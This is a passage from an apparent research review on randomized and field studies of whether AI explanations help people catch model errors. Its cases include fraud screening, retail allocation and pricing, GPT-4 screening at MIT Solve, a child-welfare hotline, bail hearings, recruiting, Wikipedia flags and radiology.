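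The sample also contained few frauds, since 500 orders at a 15% fraud rate include about 75. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and about 40% with the real explanations. That is a difference of several frauds per screen, which could easily be chance. The experiment could also have missed an improvement of the same size. It is good evidence that two of the explanations slowed these analysts down, but weaker evidence that explanations didn't affect their decisions.

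Neither experiment directly measured whether explanations help people recognise the model's mistakes. Both report how many frauds and honest orders the analysts judged correctly, but neither used a cut-off score to count how often the analysts followed the model's right and wrong advice.

All the orders were months or years old, so the analysts' mistakes caused no fraud losses or customer complaints. The analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, and they told the researchers that learning from feedback was an important part of their normal work.

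### Which differences from the workplace matter

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which change reversed the effect of the score or removed the apparent benefit of explanations. Chance may also have contributed, since the 2021 benefit was not statistically significant. But the fraud rate and the cost of each kind of mistake certainly matter, because they can change which screen appears to work best even if people make the same decisions. A laboratory study can easily reproduce both by using the natural mix of cases and weighting errors by their cost.

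The option to escalate also matters, because forcing a choice between accepting and rejecting would hide any change in how often analysts express doubt. The analysts escalated less than half as often when the score appeared. They may have had less reason for doubt, or the score may have made them less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the second effect in experiments where people could decline to answer. Paying people with AI advice for accuracy made them decline more often, but still less often than people without the advice.

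Pay is harder to get right. A laboratory participant loses a few cents by making a mistake, while a fraud analyst can lose her employer hundreds of dollars. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the trade-off between effort and reward as a formula. A perfectly rational person follows the AI whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Here P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is now the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 5 cents, a wrong one carries no penalty and thinking takes effort worth one cent. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then follow any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. If a right answer earns a dollar, the same person should follow the AI only if it is right at least 79% of the time.

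The researchers tested different payments on 180 people who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they worked out the answer themselves instead of accepting the AI's. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for working it out themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | AI's answer accepted | Accuracy |
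|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Pay greatly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer but barely affected accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point differences in accuracy as highly significant, but effects that small would not normally be significant with 60 people per group. Some of the apparent independence was also fake, because people who could earn a bonus on every photograph often chose to "solve" it and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Several said they did this for the money.

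Other studies have found mixed results on whether paying for accuracy helps. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but each participant worked under both rates, and the contrast may have made the larger one more motivating. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not significantly raise people's accuracy and did not appear to reduce overreliance. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) also found that small accuracy bonuses did not change crowd workers' behaviour, and questions whether such payments can stand in for the consequences of real mistakes.

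*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, most set their payments by rule of thumb, and just 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. If participants in a study that pays a flat fee ignore the explanations, the fee may be part of the reason.

However, a larger bonus would not reproduce a fraud team's incentives, because the timing differs. Participants are usually paid soon after they finish. An analyst's employer may judge her on speed every day, but the disputed charges that reveal her mistakes take months to arrive.

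## Randomized trials of explanations inside organizations

The fraud analysts judged old orders, so their mistakes cost the merchant nothing. Other organizations have tried explanations in current work, such as stocking shops, pricing clearance goods, tracking loans and choosing start-ups to support. Most of these studies measured how often people followed a model, how much they trusted it or how much the company sold. These measures are useful to a company whose staff ignore a good model.

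But such results don't show whether employees noticed when the model was wrong, because that requires establishing which recommendations were mistakes. Of the workplace studies described here, only a trial at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for start-ups with a social purpose, did this.

### Stock allocation at a fashion company

At Tapestry, which owns the Coach and Kate Spade brands, employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few handbags sells out, and one that gets too many is left with stock that another shop could have sold.

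*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment in which two models advised the allocators. According to Brown's MIT Sloan article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half of the decisions came with advice from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Allocators could follow only the simple model's reasoning.

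An invented example shows how easy the simple model is to follow. Suppose a shop sold 10, 20 and 30 handbags in the last three weeks, and the model gives the weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 23

An allocator can see that last week's sales account for 15 of the 23. If she believes that a passing tour group bought ten of last week's bags, she can change last week's sales figure from 30 to 20 and send 18. She may be right about the tour group, or she may have thought of it only because 23 looked high.

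When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and did better with it, although the two models performed about equally well. Brown reports that overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They describe what they call *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which a person rejects a recommendation because she overestimates how well she understands the process behind it. The simple model, unlike the machine-learning model, gave allocators a rule they could dispute. When its output surprised them, they looked for the cause, made up a story connecting the inputs to the output, and used that story to overrule the model.

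At Tapestry, visible reasoning seems to have made people reject good advice, whereas written reasons in the dermatology experiment made lay people follow more bad advice. A simple rule lets people see what the model has left out, and they may easily overestimate how much a missing fact matters.

The interviews also suggested that respected colleagues influenced acceptance. Allocators knew some of their peers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and they took this as a sign that they could rely on it. DeStefano and colleagues call this *social proofing* and attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of trusted peers and a model that nobody could examine for flaws.

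The colleagues' role makes the experiment hard to interpret as a test of explanations. The two models differed in method, data and who had worked on them, as well as in how easy they were to understand. A cleaner trial would have given everyone the machine-learning model and shown its reasons for a random half of the decisions. The *Harvard Business Review* article about the study is titled "People May Be More Trusting of AI When They Can't See How It Works". That may be true, but the allocators at Tapestry might have trusted the model because they knew who had tested it.

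Average sales also don't show which overrides were mistakes. The simple model didn't account for holidays, so an allocator who raised its number before Christmas may well have been right. The result implies only that the allocators' bad overrides outweighed their good ones.

### Clearance prices at Zara

At the fashion retailer Zara, an explanation of results seems to have made managers follow a model more. Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro studied managers' use of an algorithm that recommended price cuts during seven clearance sales. According to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from Saez de Tejada Cuenca's business school, managers who followed the algorithm in a pilot test raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then introduced it worldwide, and managers started ignoring it, sometimes more than half the time. They usually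 cut prices sooner or further than it advised, and those who more often departed from its advice earned less.

Managers received weekly reports on how much stock was left and were used to clearing it as fast as possible, whereas the algorithm was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale.

Suppose a shop has 100 coats to clear. A manager who cuts the price to $50 sells them all in the first week for a total of $5,000. The algorithm recommends charging $65 first and then $35. At $65, 60 coats sell for a total of $3,900, and the other 40 then sell at $35 for $1,400. That makes $5,300, or 6% more. But after the first week, the stock report shows 40 unsold coats, so the manager who followed the algorithm appears to be doing badly.

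Zara changed its dashboards to show managers their actual revenue in a form that was easier to interpret. Managers followed the recommendations more, with the largest increase among those who had overridden them most often. IESE recommends comparing results with the previous season's so managers can see how a new pricing method performs against their old one.

The evidence from Zara is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. The study draws on records from successive sales, and Zara changed the dashboards after the problem appeared. By then managers had more experience with the algorithm, which could account for some of the improvement. Most managers also departed from the advice more often when they had too many recommendations to check.

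The explanations at Zara and Tapestry had different contents, which may explain their seemingly contradictory results. Tapestry's allocators saw how a model reached its number, which gave them something to dispute, while Zara's managers saw what happened after they set a price. Staff at both companies were rejecting too much good advice, so a display that raised acceptance of every recommendation equally could have increased revenue without teaching them to spot the model's errors.

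### Trust among bank staff and customers

Carter and Hersh's *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide* reports an experiment at a large bank that randomized explanations of one model. The model predicted whether a loan's final disbursement, the last payment to the borrower, would be late. The researchers surveyed 685 analysts and managers before and after they saw the predictions on a dashboard.

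A randomly chosen group also saw explanations. Some charts described the model as a whole, showing which inputs mattered most and how its output changed as one input varied. For individual loans, the group saw a waterfall chart of Shapley values, the kind of chart that confused several people in the diabetes study.

Overall, the explanations increased trust in the predictions by 4.5%. Senior employees and self-described AI novices started out much less trusting than others, but within these two groups, those who saw the explanations were five to seven times as likely to trust the predictions as those who did not. Carter and Hersh infer that the explanations made little difference to AI experts. They suggest that suitable tools could narrow the gap between employees who are comfortable with AI and those who aren't.

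A large ratio like this can describe a small change. If 2% of a group trust a model without explanations and 12% trust it with them, trust has risen sixfold, but 88% still don't trust the model.

The trial measured trust, so it can't show whether the employees who came to trust the model were right to do so. The bank could have checked this, because it eventually learns whether each disbursement was late. The main complication is that an analyst who believes a warning may prevent the delay, making a correct prediction look like a false alarm.

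Companies also explain decisions to customers, usually hoping to satisfy them. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) combines a field experiment at a technology firm with several online experiments. It compares explanations of how an algorithm decides with explanations of the goal the company uses it for. People considered explanations of the goal fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A company that measured only satisfaction might therefore choose an explanation that hides a fault the customer would want to challenge.

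In lending, even a count of overrides can be hard to interpret. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders in the experiment in which many avoided explanations. Those who learned that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. Some of these overrides may count as rejecting good advice if the goal is to predict who will repay, but if the goal is to lend fairly, participants were responding to a bad reason that the explanation exposed. The lender has to decide which goal applies before it can measure appropriate reliance.

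### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges. Its staff normally screen out about half of each year's applications, and outside judges choose finalists from the rest. To pass the screening, an application must be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge, use technology, and be good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The screeners consider the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

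In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 draft, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that they randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to a challenge on health equity. The 228 people who screened these applications were 20 MIT Solve staff, 52 of its reviewers and affiliates, and 156 students or recent graduates. Half of the 228 were undergraduates at the University of Washington who took part for course credit, though articles about the study sometimes call all of them "experienced evaluators".

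Each person worked under two of three conditions, in a random order:

- In the first condition, the screener had no AI recommendation.
- In the second, she saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the project on each criterion.
- In the third, she saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

The screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 21 per project under each condition. Unlike the comparison at Tapestry, this design kept the model the same and changed only what people saw, so the second condition was the equivalent of a score-only condition.

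GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, using examples of passes and failures from the previous year. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a percentage for how likely the project was to meet the criterion. The researchers counted anything under 75% as a failure, partly because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the applications. They admit that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and that the percentages were not true probabilities. A score of 70% became a recommendation to fail, and screeners in the second condition saw only the recommendation.

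GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 projects, or 42%, while people without its advice passed 68%. Anyone who followed GPT-4 more closely would therefore reject more projects, whether or not the projects deserved rejection.

### Written reasons and wrongful rejections

In the newest version of the study, recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. The technology-news article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the reasons made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting a project. Screeners then rejected more projects that an expert panel would have passed. The researchers blame the reasons for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

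In an ESSEC Knowledge interview, *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives more striking numbers for projects that GPT-4 recommended rejecting but the experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also saw reasons overrode it 40% of the time.

Across all of GPT-4's rejections, right and wrong, screeners overrode about 40% when they saw only the recommendation and 35% when they also saw reasons, according to the draft. With recommendations alone, they overrode wrong rejections twice as often as rejections in general, so they were fairly good at noticing mistakes. Screeners who also saw reasons overrode 40% of wrong rejections and 35% of all rejections, so they showed little of that ability.

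This comparison is rough because it combines different versions of the analysis, and the interview doesn't include the number of projects the experts thought GPT-4 had wrongly rejected. If they thought three of the 28 rejections were wrong, for example, each of Ayoubi's percentages would come from about 60 decisions on the same three projects, and one unusually persuasive text could have had a large effect.

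The draft also breaks down how often people's decisions agreed with GPT-4's recommendations:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Across all recommendations, the reasons raised agreement by only two points, so a company that tracked only overall agreement would conclude that they had hardly any effect. On matters of opinion, however, the reasons made people 12 points more likely to accept a rejection (p = 0.006), and experts responded much as the students did.

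The difference between fact and opinion fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. If GPT-4 writes that a project has no prototype, the screener can look for one in the application. If it writes that the project isn't good enough, she has only her own impression to weigh against a fluent argument. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that people agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Since GPT-4 wrote all the reasons, their consistency is weak evidence that they were correct.

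Screeners also had little time to check anything. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each project, and GPT-4's reasons ran to around 200 words per criterion. Most people would need longer than the time allowed just to read the reasons for all five criteria, without looking at the application. With an hour per project, the same reasons might have helped screeners decide what to check.

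The evidence that people checked less is mixed. Decision times in the draft were the same in all three conditions, which the time limit would explain, and the number of mouse clicks differed only slightly (p = 0.09). When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a project on a factual criterion, people who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection. Each 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the project. Lane and colleagues interpret the extra clicks as scrutiny, but the disagreement may have come first, since someone who already disagrees has a reason to look for supporting evidence.

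Another weakness of the comparison with no AI is that screeners in every condition, including the control group, could open an AI-written summary of the project. This is a bigger problem for estimating how much the recommendations helped than for comparing recommendations with and without reasons.

### How the reading changed

The researchers collected all the data between April and June 2024, but their account of the results has changed considerably. In the draft's title, they asked whether there was a "narrative AI advantage", and their main result was the 12-point rise in agreement. They concluded that AI could make factual screening more consistent, but that matters of opinion still needed human oversight. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, another early version by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, reached much the same conclusion. Both versions emphasised "AI interaction expertise", a proposed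 skill in questioning and using what an AI produces.

The draft reported decision quality only in a supplementary analysis. Screeners who saw recommendations alone picked better projects, as rated by external judges, than either of the other groups. The 2025 paper made quality part of its main argument, but it found that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, with or without reasons, and that reasons did not improve their choices further. The newest version again reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons.

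Every version found that reasons increased agreement with GPT-4, at least for some recommendations, but none found that reasons led to better choices than the recommendations alone. It is less certain whether reasons merely fail to help or cancel the whole benefit of the AI's advice. The answer has changed between analyses of the same decisions, so it probably depends on how the researchers measured quality.

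### What the expert panel can establish

For the newest version, an expert panel decided which screening decisions were mistakes. The panel had four experts, according to Okoone's company blog post about the study, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. According to Ayoubi, experts rated all the projects, including those that GPT-4 recommended rejecting, so the researchers could count both wrongful rejections and wrongful passes, which the online merchant usually can't do.

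The panel is a reasonable judge of whether the screeners did the job MIT Solve gave them, which was to pass good applications on to people with more time and knowledge. It therefore matters if screeners rejected a project that experts would have wanted to see. Random assignment also makes the comparison between conditions fair in one respect, because the same ratings applied to every screener. If the experts were merely inconsistent, that would tend to obscure a difference between conditions rather than create one.

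But expert approval does not prove that a project would have improved anyone's health. The draft notes that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to judge even after someone has carried it out. Experts may also share a preference for familiar kinds of project, so a screener who accepted an unusual but excellent idea would be marked wrong if the panel disliked it. The 2025 paper raises the concern that written reasons may lead people to reject promising unconventional projects, but the panel's judgments can show this only if its members recognise that promise.

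A panel isn't needed to confirm whether a start-up has a prototype. The reasons had their clearest effect on matters of opinion, where a panel is hard to replace and its verdict is least certain. Following the accepted and rejected start-ups for several years would provide another kind of evidence, but MIT Solve's winners receive money and support, so their later success would partly reflect having won.

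### When extra rejections pay

With GPT-4's reasons, screeners passed fewer good projects but also fewer weak ones. Whether that is a bad result depends on which mistake does more harm. MIT Solve loses a promising start-up when a screener wrongly rejects it, while passing a weak one mainly takes up some of the judges' time. Okoone reports that the researchers think written explanations might suit fraud detection, compliance checks and quality control, where an organization may prefer cautious reviewers.

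At the online merchant, though, rejecting an order pays only if its chance of fraud is above about 21%, and about 15% of the orders in the review queue are fraudulent. If written reasons only made analysts reject more orders at random, the merchant would lose money.

The reasons would be worth having only if they directed the extra rejections towards fraud. Ayoubi's figures from MIT Solve suggest that reasons made people worse at choosing which rejections to accept.

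## How people respond when a live model is wrong

People can catch a model's mistakes without an explanation if they have information the model lacks. A few studies have looked for this in real workplaces, where a technical fault had produced wrong outputs or researchers had hidden the model's advice in half the cases. None randomized whether people saw an explanation, but they show how professionals cope with an imperfect model when they also have the usual resources of their job, such as case files, phone calls and supervisors.

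### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, their screens have shown a risk score from 1 to 20. A program computes it from county records, including those of the family's past contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. If the score for a child's risk of having to leave home reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker who wants to close such a case needs a supervisor's approval.

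The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the model might score a family with several past reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with what the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers treated those with understated scores very differently:

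| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Families investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families that were labelled mandatory because of the fault, compared with 66% of all families labelled mandatory. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correct and mistaken labels is somewhat wider than nine points.

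The workers could make these corrections without spotting the fault because they had heard the caller and could open the county's data system, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Someone who reads the file and finds five earlier reports will probably order an investigation whatever the score is.

This limits how far the result applies to other errors. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. When a model has the right inputs and still makes a bad prediction, the file may support the prediction, and the workers could do much worse.

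Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share had risen from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the tool. If the displayed score made no difference to these families, it is unclear why the tool had any effect on them. The families with understated scores may have been unusually serious cases, since wrongly setting an input to zero changes it only if its true value isn't zero.

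### Bail hearings with and without a score

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used at these hearings. The assessment uses age and criminal record to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

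If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the ratings, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. Otherwise the judge received no printout. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

Counts for the first 1,891 cases appear in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

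| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 705 of 943 | 705 of 948 |
| Judge released when the system recommended bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Judge set bail when the system recommended release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge agreed with the system | 70% | 76% |

The printout changed which people got signature bonds but hardly changed how many did. The left-hand column also shows why a count of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. The judge's decisions differed from the system's recommendations in 24% of hearings with a printout and in 30% of hearings where the judge didn't see the recommendation. A court that logged only the hearings with a printout would not have had the 30% figure for comparison.

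To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count how often the judge released someone who then committed a crime, and how often the judge set bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly. But because the court assigned the printouts essentially at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, fewer of them can have faced bail there.

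The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works:

- Without the printout, 22.4% of all arrestees got a signature bond and committed a new crime. With it, the figure was 21.3%, so wrongful releases fell by about one point.
- Without the printout, 52.4% got a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, the figure was 53.1%, so unnecessary bail also fell by a little under one point.

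Together that is nearly two points fewer errors, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range from nine points fewer to almost six points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method, and found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. In the cases where the system recommended bail, they also found that the printout did not make the judge significantly better at identifying people who could safely go free. This is the trial's closest measure of whether the judge overrode the right recommendations.

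No group of arrestees had their bail decided by the system alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. They knew what happened when the judge released someone despite the system's recommendation to set bail. But they couldn't know what would have happened if the judge had released people on the system's recommendation instead of setting bail, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. Across that whole range, the system alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone is the better choice if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show whether the judge or the system is better.

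The full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, had similar results. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% without it. But 28% of all arrestees committed new crimes with the printout and 27% without it.

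Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The ratings did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and bail seems to change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. The second reason could explain why crime didn't fall, but not why the judge's errors didn't fall, because the error measure depends only on what people would do if released. The weak ratings more likely explain that. The result is also typical of the courts. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

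The same judge handled cases with and without printouts, so habits learned from the printouts could have carried over to the other hearings. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but the test may have been too weak to detect it, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

### A better model and less careful recruiters

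A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but people may check less carefully for the ones that remain. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a model of effort much like the one Vasconcelos and colleagues applied to mazes. Suppose that checking a job application takes effort worth 20% of the reward for a right decision, and always reveals the truth. A recruiter whose AI is wrong 15% of the time does best by trusting it, and she gets 85% of her decisions right. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worth the effort, and she gets all of them right. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they check, so any advantage of the weaker AI would be smaller in practice.

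Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and choose candidates by mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and had practised with it.

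Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent more time on each application and followed the advice less often than those with the 85%-accurate AI. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence. On a simple count of right and wrong decisions, their lead was too small to rule out chance. The comparison included 81 people, after Dell'Acqua excluded those who failed an attention check. The two AIs used different algorithms, so the weaker one's mistakes may also have been easier to notice.

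The result has been exaggerated in retelling. In Dell'Acqua's data, both imperfect AIs improved accuracy compared with no AI, but Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick that says recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than recruiters with no AI.

Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the weaker AI's advantage. They did better than less experienced colleagues with the 75% accurate AI and worse with the perfect one. This suggests that they were more willing to override any AI, which helps only when the AI is often wrong. Although Dell'Acqua calls the study a field experiment, the recruiters were not filling a real job, so nobody would have had to work with a bad hire.

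### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia's volunteers undo, or "revert", edits that damage an article. A tool called RCFilters helps them by putting coloured flags on edits when a classifier's estimate of the probability that they are damaging is above a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are nearly the same, so a sudden jump in reverts at that point must come mainly from the flag. Measuring the flag's effect this way is called a regression discontinuity.

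TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied flagging in 23 language editions of Wikipedia. They found that flags made volunteers revert more edits, especially edits by established users, whom volunteers otherwise tend to trust. To judge whether the reverts were fair, they checked how often a third person undid them. This happened less often when the edit had been flagged, which suggests that the flags did not simply cause more mistaken reverts.

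However, the third person may have seen the same flag. If so, fewer reversals could mean that volunteers made fewer mistakes, or that both the volunteer and the third person deferred to the classifier. Volunteers did not always follow it, and left about 15% of edits in place even around the threshold for "very likely damaging". The study did not establish how many of those edits were harmless, so we can't tell how often the volunteers were right to ignore the classifier.

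### Override records from clinics

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It argues that each override contains useful information, whereas people usually treat such figures as a sign that the alerts are failing. Its reason is that a clinician who knows the patient has compared the recommendation with an alternative and preferred the alternative. An override may be informative when she has made that comparison, but she may also dismiss an alert because she has already dealt with the problem, or because it is her fiftieth that day.

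A reported override rate can be ambiguous. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI tools that look for bleeding in the brain, gives an "override frequency" for each product. For Viz.ai ICH it is 21.6%, which is higher than both the tool's false alarm rate on scans without bleeding (3.9%) and the share of bleeds it misses (15.0%).

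Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding. The tool would raise 85 correct alarms and about 35 false ones, and it would miss 15 bleeds, so it would be wrong about 50 scans. If radiologists overrode 21.6% of all its outputs, at least 166 of the 216 overrides would have rejected a correct answer. If they overrode 21.6% of its alarms, there would be about 26 overrides, and all of them could have been right. A log of overrides is therefore of little use unless it makes clear what the rate is a percentage of and includes the true diagnosis for each scan.

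A breast-screening study did have the true diagnoses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist to read each mammogram corrected some kinds of AI false alarm much more often than others:

| What the AI had wrongly marked | False alarms corrected |
|---|---|
| Large calcium deposits | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| Tiny calcium deposits | 81 of 177 (46%) |
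| Benign masses | 9 of 42 (21%) |

Large calcium deposits are usually harmless and easy to recognise, while a benign mass can look much like a cancer. The pattern fits Fok and Weld's view that people reject bad advice when they can check it easily. The totals differ from the false-alarm counts elsewhere in the same paper, such as 33 for large deposits, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

False alarms may also lead people to ignore the AI when it is right. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used the tool. About half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. If the radiologists act as they answered, the tool will seldom change their minds about a bleed they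 have missed, but a survey can't show whether they do.

### Facts, time and authority

The hotline workers had the best source of independent information, because the fault had corrupted the score but not the records they could open. The judge also had information that the system lacked, including the police officer's account, but did not become measurably better at overriding the system. Extra information helps only if it is relevant to the mistake, and a sworn account of an arrest may be of little use in predicting whether someone will return to court.

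People also need time and a reason to use the information they have. The recruiters could open each section of an application with a click, but those with the better AI spent less time looking. A third of the radiologists in the survey said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the detector's benefits. Accountability may help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions relied less blindly on automation.

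The right to override matters most when workers can practically use it. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a mandatory label, yet they left about a third of those cases uninvestigated. The rule may have discouraged some good overrides, but it may also have improved others by giving workers a reason to find evidence before seeking approval. Researchers can't use the records to separate these effects, because the same rule applied to every case with the label.

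The effect of an explanation is just as hard to isolate, because none of these studies compared the same output with and without one. The hotline's screen showed no explanation. In Dane County, the judge received either the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, or none of these, so the trial measured their combined effect. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy, and the Wikipedia study measured the effect of a coloured flag.

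De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation at the hotline could have helped workers catch the fault or made them more likely to miss it. If the screen had listed the model's inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero beside "past reports" for a family she knew well, and the county might have found the fault much sooner. Or she might have accepted the list as a summary of the file and never opened the file. Planting false scores in child-abuse cases to find out would be unethical, but the county could randomize whether the list appears beside genuine scores and compare how workers handle the errors that occur on their own.

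## What to randomize and how to follow learning over time

A field experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation by showing the same model output to two comparable groups, only one of which also sees the explanation. To test an explanation panel on live orders this way, the online merchant would have to choose what each group of analysts will see and what to assign at random. It would also have to run the test long enough for habits to form, because analysts who study the panel in week one may only glance at it by week twenty.

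### Comparison groups

A full test has four groups, all of which see the details of the order. One group sees nothing else, one also sees the model's score, one sees the score with an explanation, and one sees the score with a placebo explanation. Each pair of groups answers a different question:

| Groups compared | Question |
|---|---|
| No model and score only | Does the score help? |
| Score only and score with explanation | Does adding the explanation help? |
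| Score only and score with placebo | Does it help to have anything that looks like an explanation? |
| Score with placebo and score with explanation | Does the content of the explanation help? |
| No model and score with explanation | Does the whole package help? |

A company considering buying a complete system may care most about the last question. But a trial with only those two groups, like the study of anaesthesiologists, can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. A gain of 10 points might be 4 points from the score and 6 from the explanation, or a gain of 15 from the score and a loss of 5 from the explanation.

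In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), students revised their answers to visual puzzles twice, and the whole gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer. A researcher who had measured accuracy only at the beginning and the end would have reported a gain of nearly 12 points for "AI with explanations".

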